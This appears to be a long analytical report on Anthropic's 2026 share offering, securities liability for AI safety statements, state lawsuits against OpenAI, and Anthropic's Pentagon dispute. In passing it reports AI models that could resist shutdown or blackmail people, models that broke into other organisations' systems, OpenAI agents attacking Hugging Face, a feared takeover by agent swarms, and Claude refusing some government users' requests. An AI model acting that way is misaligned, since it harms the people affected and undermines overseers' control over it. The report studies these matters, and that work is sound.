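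A company can still announce that it is planning an offering. Anthropic did so on 1 June under Rule 135, which permits only a few basic facts, and added that the notice was "not an offer to sell securities". According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a company must then publish its registration statement and every confidential draft at least 15 days before the road show, a round of sales meetings with investors. Anthropic published these documents on 26 October and set its price 23 days later. When the Los Angeles Times columnist behind *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) asked about the filing that week, the company declined to comment, citing the quiet period.

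The SEC can delay an offering if executives talk too freely. It delayed the software company Salesforce's offering in May 2004 after chief executive Marc Benioff cooperated with a New York Times article. Salesforce completed the offering six weeks after the Times article appeared, according to CRN's *Google Playboy Article May Raise Concerns*.

Google had a similar problem that summer. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, talked to Playboy on 22 April, a week before the company filed, but the magazine published the interview in August, just before the sale. The legal blog post *Google to Playboy* (2004) reported that Google added the whole interview to its registration statement as an appendix, with a new risk factor that corrected three of the founders' statements. According to CBS News, Google complained in the filing that the article presented statements "in isolation" and left out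 many of the related risks.

CRN's *Google Concedes 'Risk Factor' From Playboy Interview, Opens Bidding* reported that Google denied breaking the law and promised to "contest vigorously" any claim that it had. But Google warned that it might have to buy back shares at their original price for a year after a violation, according to Search Engine Journal's *Does Playboy Interview Violate Google IPO?* The offering went ahead within a week. The shares rose above their $85 offer price, so few buyers would have wanted to return them. The SEC charged Google under section 5 the next year, but that case concerned employees' stock options.

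### Where Amodei's September essay stood

On 12 September 2026, between Anthropic's confidential draft and its public filing, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for the industry to slow down. No regulator is known to have said whether the essay complied with the publicity rules, and there is no sign that Anthropic had to attach it to the prospectus, as Google had to with its interview.

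Anthropic would have had a reasonable defence. Since 2005, an SEC rule has protected statements made more than 30 days before a company files, provided that they don't refer to the offering and the company takes reasonable steps to prevent their further distribution during those 30 days. The essay appeared 44 days before the public filing. The last condition is harder to meet for an essay that newspapers around the world were quoting, although the company only has to take steps within its control.

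A warning is also an unusual way to sell shares. Amodei wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). A regulator could answer that the essay helped sell Anthropic's shares by advertising the power of its technology and the company's caution. That argument has some force, but it would be hard to show that a call to slow the business down had lured anyone into investing.

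John Coffee, a securities law expert at Columbia, said companies often amend their filings before an offering and can do so quickly, according to Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* The same rules applied to Altman, since OpenAI had also submitted paperwork for a listing. On the day of Amodei's essay, he spoke directly about an offering, but only to put it off, telling Fortune that this would be "an ill-advised moment to go public".

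The SEC normally waits at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect before publishing its correspondence with the company. For Anthropic, that means mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The letters may show whether SEC staff asked about the essay.

### Liability for the prospectus

Under section 11 of the Securities Act, people who bought shares in an offering can sue if the registration statement contained an important false statement, or left out a fact that the company had to include or that readers needed to avoid being misled. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. Amodei, the other directors and the banks that sold the shares could defend themselves by proving that they had made a reasonable investigation, but Anthropic could not use that defense.

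The damages depend on how far the shares fall below the offer price. If Anthropic's shares fell to half of $83, a buyer who still held them could claim up to $41.50 a share. Across the whole $81.3 billion offering, the total would be about $40.7 billion, minus any part of the fall that Anthropic could show had another cause. Someone who paid $111.50 on the first morning could still claim only for the drop below $83. The shares were at $106.45 on 30 November, so investors who still held them had no loss that section 11 covers.

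Buyers must also show that their shares came from the offering, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2023 in a case about the software company Slack. Proving this will get harder once Anthropic's employees and early investors start selling their shares on the exchange.

Coffee told Hindustan Times that once the SEC had signed off on Anthropic's disclosures, those disclosures would limit the company's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck. The protection comes from having warned the buyers. The SEC doesn't guarantee that a filing is true, and a company can't use the agency's review as a defence if the filing is false.

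### Liability for later statements

Rule 10b-5, issued under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, covers misleading statements connected with buying or selling any security. It applied to Anthropic and OpenAI when both were private, and it covers speeches and social media posts as well as filings. But shareholders find it harder to win under this rule than under section 11. They have to show that the speaker knew the statement was misleading or was reckless about whether it was, that they themselves relied on the statement, and that the deception caused their loss.

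Silence alone is usually not grounds for an investor lawsuit. In Macquarie v. Moab (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over half-truths under Rule 10b-5's ban on misleading statements, but not over pure omissions. A chief executive who never mentions a model's test results therefore faces less legal risk than one who announces the tests it passed and leaves out those it failed.

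### Facts, opinions, forecasts and boasts

Courts treat these four kinds of statement differently. The examples in the table are invented.

| Kind | Example | When it can mislead investors |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "We delayed this model by six weeks" | The company did not delay it |
| Opinion | "We believe this model is safe enough to release" | The speaker doesn't believe it, or leaves out facts that undermine its basis |
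| Forecast | "Our new safeguards will be ready by June" | The speaker knows they won't be, or has no reasonable basis for the date |
| Vague boast | "We care deeply about safety" | Rarely, unless the company ties it to specific facts that are false |

The Supreme Court set the test for opinions in Omnicare (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, said in its registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The government later accused it of taking kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't become an untrue statement of fact because it turns out to be wrong. Investors can still sue if the speaker left out facts about how the opinion was formed, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume.

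Suppose Anthropic's directors wrote that they believed a model's safeguards were adequate, but didn't mention that the whole testing team had told them the opposite. They could be liable even if they sincerely disagreed with the testers. Leaving out one tester's concerns would probably not make them liable, because the Court said investors should expect some facts to weigh against a stated opinion.

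Under a safe harbour Congress created in 1995, investors usually can't sue a listed company over a forecast that came with meaningful warnings about what might go wrong, or that the speaker didn't know was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings because investors have no past public reports to check forecasts against and the sellers have a strong reason to talk up the price. The safe harbour also protects only companies that already report to the SEC, so it did not cover Amodei's September prediction about AI swarms. A similar prediction made after the listing would probably qualify.

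Even in a public offering, judges can dismiss a complaint about a forecast if specific warnings beside it kept it from misleading investors. This gives lawyers another reason to write long lists of risks.

Judges usually dismiss complaints about vague boasts because no sensible investor relies on them. But a judge refused to dismiss a case against Massey Energy, a coal company that had told investors safety came first and had published accident rates as proof. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, shareholders alleged that the rates were false, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. A chief executive who merely says he cares about safety runs less legal risk than one who publishes figures or makes exact promises, which rewards vagueness on a subject where the public needs detail.

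### How the prospectus describes the danger

Anthropic's list of risks is unusually long. It runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Boston 25 News reported in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that the list fills 93 of the filing's 335 pages, while SpaceX's fills 38 of more than 250.

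The table compares the filing's wording with Amodei's statements. Most of the filing's wording is as quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, but its language on slowing down comes from Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. Amodei's estimate of the odds comes from Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, and most of his other statements come from Infobae's account of his September essay.

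| Subject | Anthropic's prospectus | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" (September 2025) |
| Size of the damage | Possibly more than the whole insurance industry could cover | Hundreds of billions of dollars from one swarm of agents |
| Understanding of the models | Anthropic's ability to measure their alignment "may decline" | Researchers understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside them |
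| Slowing down | Safety measures could cost revenue and slow progress relative to competitors | The industry must slow down; on listing day, Anthropic will take as long as it needs |

The warnings that reporters quoted from the filing include neither a probability of catastrophe nor a date, although Amodei has given both. He wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that "we are considerably closer to real danger in 2026 than we were in 2023".

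The filing's warning about insurance is at least as alarming as Amodei's essays. Anthropic said it might be unable to buy cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. A disaster on the scale Amodei described could cost more than the roughly $237 billion the company had in cash and short-term investments after its share sales.

The filing makes weaker commitments about decisions that would hurt shareholders financially. Anthropic told investors that its board might put the public benefit first and that the company makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, but it did not promise to accept any particular loss. The Los Angeles Times reported that Anthropic also wrote that it "cannot assure" investors it will achieve its stated purpose.

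Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" in the filing. He objects that the company mentions existential risk briefly and in the passive voice, treats most alignment problems as ordinary technical ones, and tries to sound like a normal company. As he reads the filing, Anthropic's business plan centers on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and the company tells investors that it will lose to rivals without it. In September, Amodei had proposed an international speed limit on the same process.

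Mowshowitz is right about the tone, but the filing does include the frightening possibilities. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that models could resist shutdown or blackmail people and acknowledged that fears of catastrophe exist "within our organization". The conflict over recursive self-improvement is harder to explain away. Amodei could answer that his speed limit would apply to every company, and that the prospectus describes a world without that limit.

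The cautious wording also has ordinary causes. The directors are legally responsible for the document, and some may not share Amodei's estimate of the odds. If they printed 25%, investors could ask how they had arrived at it. A risk factor also has to explain how buyers might lose money, so lawyers tend to describe a disaster in terms of customers, lawsuits and regulation. The State of AI, a website, had predicted this kind of wording, because securities law assumes the worst outcome is financial. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common.

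A warning can also mislead investors if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data when the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A federal appeals court in San Francisco let shareholders sue over this, and in 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed Facebook's appeal without deciding it. Anthropic warned that its models could gain access to other organisations' systems when they had already done so, but it had announced the break-ins in July, so investors could hardly claim that the warning hid them.

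### Exposure from two sides

Investors could sue Anthropic if its safety promises proved insincere. Suppose internal messages showed that Amodei had released a model he thought was unsafe to meet a revenue target, and the shares collapsed after an accident. Shareholders would quote his listing-day pledge to take as long as safety required. Anthropic's lawyers would call the pledge a vague statement of intent, but evidence that he never meant to keep it would greatly weaken this defence.

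Shareholders could also sue if the company hid a known danger. The State of AI pointed out before the filing that Anthropic's staff might contradict the company. After the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September, a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI at more than 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* By acknowledging that such fears exist inside the company, Anthropic made it harder for shareholders to claim later that it had hidden them.

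Frank disclosure also protects a company that does slow down. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model "for more than a month", Tech Trenches reported. This is probably the delay Amodei announced on 30 November. Anyone who bought shares in the offering would therefore have a poor case for claiming that the delay surprised them. Investors could have read about it a month before the shares rose on 30 November, which is another reason not to treat the rise as approval of the delay.

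The Tech Trenches blogger doubts that outsiders can verify the pause, because only Anthropic knows its original schedule. But he believes the company delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. For the same reason, a chief executive's promise is more credible when his company repeats it in a filing.

### The states' cases against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI. Each filed in their own state's courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). They accuse the company of knowingly misleading the public about ChatGPT's safety (Field, 2026, *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks*). They also allege that the chatbot reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached people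 to hurt themselves or others.

The states suing OpenAI rely on consumer protection law and on public nuisance, a claim that a company has endangered the community, so unlike shareholders, they don't need to show that an investor lost money. They want penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Report.az's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). Such an order would restrict the company far more than a typical shareholder settlement, which mostly moves money from the company and its insurers to former and current investors.

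Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* reports that Arizona also claims OpenAI let commercial priorities displace its public mission. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that no system is perfect and that the company had added protections for younger users. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

By early December 2026, no shareholder was publicly known to have sued Anthropic or OpenAI over their leaders' statements about safety. The states' cases could make such a suit against OpenAI easier, because documents showing that the company misled customers might also show that it misled investors. If OpenAI goes public while important cases are pending, it will have to describe them in its prospectus, and people who buy shares after reading about them will have less basis for claiming they weren't warned.

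## Refusing a customer: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic lost a powerful customer in February 2026 over one of Amodei's safety positions. The company refused to let the US military use Claude for two purposes. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Defense Department tried to cut the company off from much of American business.

### What the Pentagon wanted

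Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest account of the negotiations. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic had loosened its usual rules for the military, for example by allowing offensive cyber operations. But its terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These bans were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a forbidden use.

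That autumn the department asked for the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". In January Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered similar wording into all its AI contracts. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that officials were pressing four leading developers to accept it.

Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Amodei explained why in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department. He argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. The weapons objection could disappear as models improve, but the surveillance objection would remain until the law changed. He also offered several times to help the department move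 to another supplier.

The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, nor weapons that operate without human involvement, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides were therefore arguing mostly about who should set the limits. The department had a reasonable case, since elected governments answer to voters and a company's chief executive does not. Michael also said Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception, an arrangement that would worry commanders.

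### The deadline

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

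On 26 February, Amodei answered in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that he believed deeply in using AI to defend democracies, but that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" accept the demand. He added that the company had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue, more than the whole Pentagon contract, by refusing to serve firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic also rejected a late compromise because it contained "legalese that would allow those safeguards to be disregarded at will", according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Michael replied on social media that Amodei had a "God-complex".

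A little over an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two separate laws.

### Why the designation threatened more than the contract

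The contract was worth at most $100 million a year, or about 2% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. Anthropic could easily afford to lose it.

A supply-chain designation also affects a supplier's other customers, because it lets the Pentagon bar contractors from using the supplier's products in their work for the department. An aircraft maker that used Claude to write software for a fighter jet, for example, might have to replace Claude. The government had historically reserved the label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026).

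Hegseth's announcement went much further. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell to the government, and Anthropic depends on them for computing and for nearly half its sales. Taken literally, the announcement would have made any of the three that supplied the military choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic. On 5 March Anthropic replied that a designation "doesn't (and can't)" restrict business unrelated to a contractor's Pentagon work. The government later conceded that the wider ban had no basis in the statute, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* (2026). But contractors had to decide what to do months before the court ruled, and a cautious lawyer might well have advised them to drop Claude altogether.

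Anthropic told a federal appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A loss of $2 billion would be ten times the full value of the Pentagon contract. The range is wide, and Anthropic had a reason to stress the upper end because it was asking for emergency relief.

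### What investors did

Most press reports about investors relied on unnamed sources. Seven told Seetharaman, Hu and Dastin of Reuters that some investors were racing to contain the dispute because they feared it could devastate the business. Two said that Amodei had discussed it with major investors and partners, including Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted other investors to look for a solution. It also found that some backers disliked Amodei's hard line and that backers disagreed about how much damage it could do.

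Jassy also met Hegseth. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* that Anthropic came up at the meeting, citing two people briefed on it. Jassy declined to take Anthropic's side, according to Fortune's summary of the same report. Amazon had good reason to avoid a public argument with either side, because it had billions invested in Anthropic and its own government business to protect, so his refusal doesn't show that he opposed Amodei. Google and Microsoft had a similar conflict of interest. Albergotti wrote on 4 March that Silicon Valley's biggest companies had stayed silent.

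The public statements were cautious. On the same day, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Amazon, Nvidia and OpenAI, wrote that it was concerned about the use of a supply-chain designation "in response to a procurement dispute". The letter did not name Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026). Later that month, the council joined three other trade groups in a court brief supporting the company. Omidyar Network, the Nathan Cummings Foundation and several other investors also signed a supporting brief in their own names, but Amazon, Google, Lightspeed and Iconiq did not sign it.

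Amodei went back to negotiating. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designations, Michael sent him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Investors may have encouraged these talks, but the two men had been exchanging drafts since December, so the talks are weak evidence of investor pressure. Amodei's public position had not changed by 5 March, when he was still seeking a deal that kept what he called "our two narrow exceptions".

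He had no special voting power when he held out, because the founders' Class F share did not yet exist. The strategic investors could have used money and computing against him, but none is publicly known to have threatened to do so over the dispute.

### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the department. Hegseth's claim that he had other suppliers was therefore true, and Anthropic's refusal did not leave the military without a frontier model. When one developer refuses a use that its rivals allow, the customer can usually change supplier.

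OpenAI and the department reportedly agreed on a "safety layer" to guard against misuse. In a message to staff dated 27 February, which The Information published on 4 March, Amodei called this "safety theater" and much of the two parties' messaging "just straight up lies". He also told employees that the department disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump and had supported AI regulation.

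Amodei wrote his message about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so it is poor evidence of what OpenAI agreed to. A safety layer could restrain the military more than the ban he was defending, because Anthropic could not detect violations of that ban. Whether it did would depend on which requests the layer blocked and whether the department could have it switched off.

Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a court brief supporting Anthropic against the government. OpenAI itself belonged to the trade group that had criticised the designation, although as a competitor it stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion.

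### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had issued designations under two laws. On 26 March Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in the California case. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war. Defense contractors could then use Claude except in their work for the Pentagon, according to MeriTalk.

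The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
| Court's view of the motive | Punishment for public criticism | Response to a refused contract term |
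| Position in November 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin found that the government's entire justification was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic could tamper with Claude after delivery, which the government later dropped. The remaining reason specific to Anthropic was that the government didn't trust the company, partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, in violation of the First Amendment. She also noted that the government was still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which was odd if it suspected the company of sabotage.

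Her judgment did not restore Anthropic's business with the department. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) explained that the department could still choose another supplier by lawful means.

In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Claude had refused some government users' requests, and a disagreement over its use in an overseas operation had left officials unsure whether it would work when they needed it. This evidence looks weaker in Lin's account. The refusals she described happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the department that he did not object to the overseas use.

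Katsas's court held that the second law was broader than the first and did not require malicious intent, but it did not reject Lin's interpretation of the first. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought both laws required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The September ruling is the more worrying one for a developer that wants to limit how customers use its models. The Pentagon can decline to buy a product if it dislikes the restrictions, as any customer can, but it can also stop its contractors from using the product in their Pentagon work. Seventeen former national security officials argued that companies can't keep their safety commitments if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic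 Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because the full court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. In the California case, the government appealed against Lin's temporary order in April, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal. After the September decision, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) reported no further action in the California case since Lin's permanent order.

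### Did the refusal pay off?

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly after the ban, although some backers had feared a disaster in March. Revenue rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to about $11.6 billion in the second, the first full quarter after the dispute, and then to $16.8 billion in the third. The first two figures are estimates based on the first-half total of $16.29 billion and third-quarter growth of 45% over the second quarter. Investors also still backed the large funding round in May.

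Total revenue doesn't measure how many customers Anthropic gained because of the refusal or lost because of the designation. The public stand on principle may have attracted some, but revenue in the first quarter already exceeded that of all of 2025, and two-thirds of the quarter had passed before the ban. Anthropic also announced Mythos in April and kept adding computing capacity.

The refusal also cost Anthropic unusually little because the company was short of computing capacity and could use what one customer freed up to serve another. Lin's first order limited the cost further by blocking Hegseth's wider ban after only four weeks. If the ban had lasted a year, Amazon, Google and Microsoft might have had to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic.

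Amodei could not have counted on that order when he refused on 26 February. He knew that Hegseth was threatening a designation, and he refused anyway. His refusal under that threat is better evidence that he would risk money for a principle than the revenue that followed. It is weaker evidence of whether he would hold back a profitable model, because refusing the Pentagon's terms did not require Anthropic to delay a release or slow its research.

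## Calling for a slower pace while seeking investors

When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, it lost a customer but did not have to slow down. On 12 September 2026, Amodei proposed that the industry slow down, while the SEC had a confidential draft of Anthropic's share sale and he was about to ask investors to fund growth.

### What Anthropic promised to do alone

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons: AI had been speeding up the development of its own successors since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He wanted every developer to act as if its own agents had carried out the attack. He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. He believed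 that by 2026 an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger.

Anthropic committed itself to only one part of Amodei's plan, letting outside evaluators work inside the company. He left limits on the speed of progress to an agreement among developers in democratic countries, and hoped that governments would later reach an understanding with authoritarian states. Evaluators don't slow progress by themselves, but they could let competitors trust each other's promises. Anthropic's own reports can't do that, because "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", an admission that *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) singled out.

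When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, it argued that a developer who slows down alone only falls behind. In July, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described how a company can win the market by racing if its rival slows down, so each company races even if both would prefer that neither did.

AI companies could make a binding agreement to slow down, but competitors who agree to hold back their products may look like a cartel. Felstead (2026), writing in Lawfare about an earlier Anthropic proposal, warned that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause. Amodei accepted that some kinds of coordination would need the government's support.

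Amodei got little of what he asked for. Altman promised to admit evaluators too, and Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly. The White House accord and a US–China hotline for AI incidents followed within weeks, but neither limits how fast anyone develops AI.

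In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for a federal law and described what Anthropic was already doing. The table draws on Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

| Subject | What Anthropic does alone | What Amodei wants the law to require |
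|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Has begun working with them | Every frontier developer admits them |
| Wait before a new frontier model helps to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment | 60 to 90 days at first, longer if a regulator decides |
| Training | Has delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks | Authorities can stop the training of models without adequate safeguards |
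| Release | Has recently paused general releases of new frontier models | Authorities can block a release that poses an unacceptable risk |

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026), who wants the company to stop altogether, is exasperated by the 14-day wait. He supposes that AI would need six more generations to escape human control, so six waits would delay that point by 84 days. Even this overstates the delay, because Anthropic's researchers can keep working with the previous model during each wait.

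On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would add 360 to 540 days of delay, which is roughly the extra year or more that Amodei said could make a large difference. The step Anthropic has taken on its own would add less than three months, so most of the benefit depends on Congress.

The measures Amodei wants every developer to adopt would also hurt Anthropic's shareholders less than if Anthropic adopted them alone. If every developer waits 90 days, Anthropic keeps its place in the market, and he wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not mean "sacrificing commercial advantage". This makes the essay easier to reconcile with the prospectus, which warns about falling behind rivals. But a joint slowdown would still cost shareholders something, because customers would have fewer reasons to spend more on AI while the company's computing bills stayed the same.

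On listing day, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident that its systems were safe "and will remain under human control". He did not mention rivals or governments. Taken literally, the promise goes further than his essay and the company's own policy, which no longer requires it to wait in a close race. The promise is also harder to check, because Anthropic decides when it is confident.

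He was more specific in a CNBC interview the same day, which the Los Angeles Times quoted. He compared AI's help with research to letting someone who had been driving at 60 miles an hour go at 200, and said Anthropic might choose to drive at 90 and use the rest of the gain to build its models properly. The company would then be moving more slowly than it could, but still 50 percent faster than before.

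### From $2 trillion to $83 a share

In early October, likely buyers thought Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). They lowered their estimates to about $1.5 trillion after an investor day on 14 October. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies listed on Nasdaq, fell 6.4%, and some buyers then talked of a value of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion.

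On 13 November, Amodei told investors at JPMorgan's headquarters that being able to secure computing power was one of the main reasons for going public, Ghaffary and Forgash reported. He had asked the industry to slow down two months earlier, and was now raising money for chips that make faster progress possible. He could fairly reply that the same chips serve customers and run safety experiments. Reuters also reported that Anthropic considered releasing a new model in response to a rival. A company can release a finished and tested model without breaking a promise to pace its work, but a competitor's launch is a commercial reason for choosing the date.

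Investors ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer, and Anthropic increased the offering from 825 million shares to about 980 million. Based on the $83 offer price, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) valued the company at $1.1 trillion counting only existing shares, or $1.5 trillion "fully diluted". The fully diluted figure also counts shares people could still obtain, for instance by exercising stock options.

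The approximate values below use the higher count, about 18 billion shares. The investors' earlier estimates may have used a different count.

| Date in November | Share price | Approximate value | The wider market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18th, offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | |
| 19th, opening | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion | |
| 19th, close | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | Nasdaq Composite fell 2.3% |
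| 20th, close | $88.91 | $1.6 trillion | |
| 23rd, close | $87.64 | $1.6 trillion | AI shares rallied |
| 24th, close | $81.91 | $1.5 trillion | Nasdaq Composite fell 1.5% |
| 30th, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion | Several software shares fell |

The first day's market figure comes from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). Anyone who bought at the opening on 19 November had lost about 27% by the close on the 24th.

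Investors and analysts blamed the fall on a wider sell-off in technology shares and on the way Anthropic had run the sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic Had the Biggest IPO Ever. The Trade Is Already Unraveling*. The company had sold more shares than it first planned, and a large portion went to existing backers. By the second morning, its banks had also used up their "green shoe", an option to buy extra shares from the company at the offer price. Banks usually sell those extra shares to investors in advance. If the price then drops, they can buy shares in the market instead, which supports the price. Anthropic's banks could no longer do this by the time the worst of the fall came.

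### Did investors mark Anthropic down for its caution?

Reuters' sources blamed October's lower estimates on slowing revenue growth, according to CNA's *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown, sources say*. Growth of 45% a quarter is slow only by this industry's standards, since it would more than quadruple a company's revenue in a year. Two other companies had recently put off or cancelled listings, and investors were worrying about how much the AI industry was borrowing.

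The dates support these sources. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and three weeks later some buyers still valued the company at $2 trillion. If his call for a slowdown had frightened them, their estimates should have fallen before they saw the revenue figures.

Caution could still have lowered the price indirectly. Amodei says Anthropic gave up much of its lead by delaying the Mythos models, and the delay may have reduced later sales. An investor who valued the company lower because of slower growth would then have been penalizing a safety decision without knowing it. A shortage of computing capacity could also have slowed growth, and the published figures don't separate the two causes.

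Economists usually study such questions with an event study. They compare a share's actual return on the day of some news with the return they would have expected from the market's movement that day:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return).

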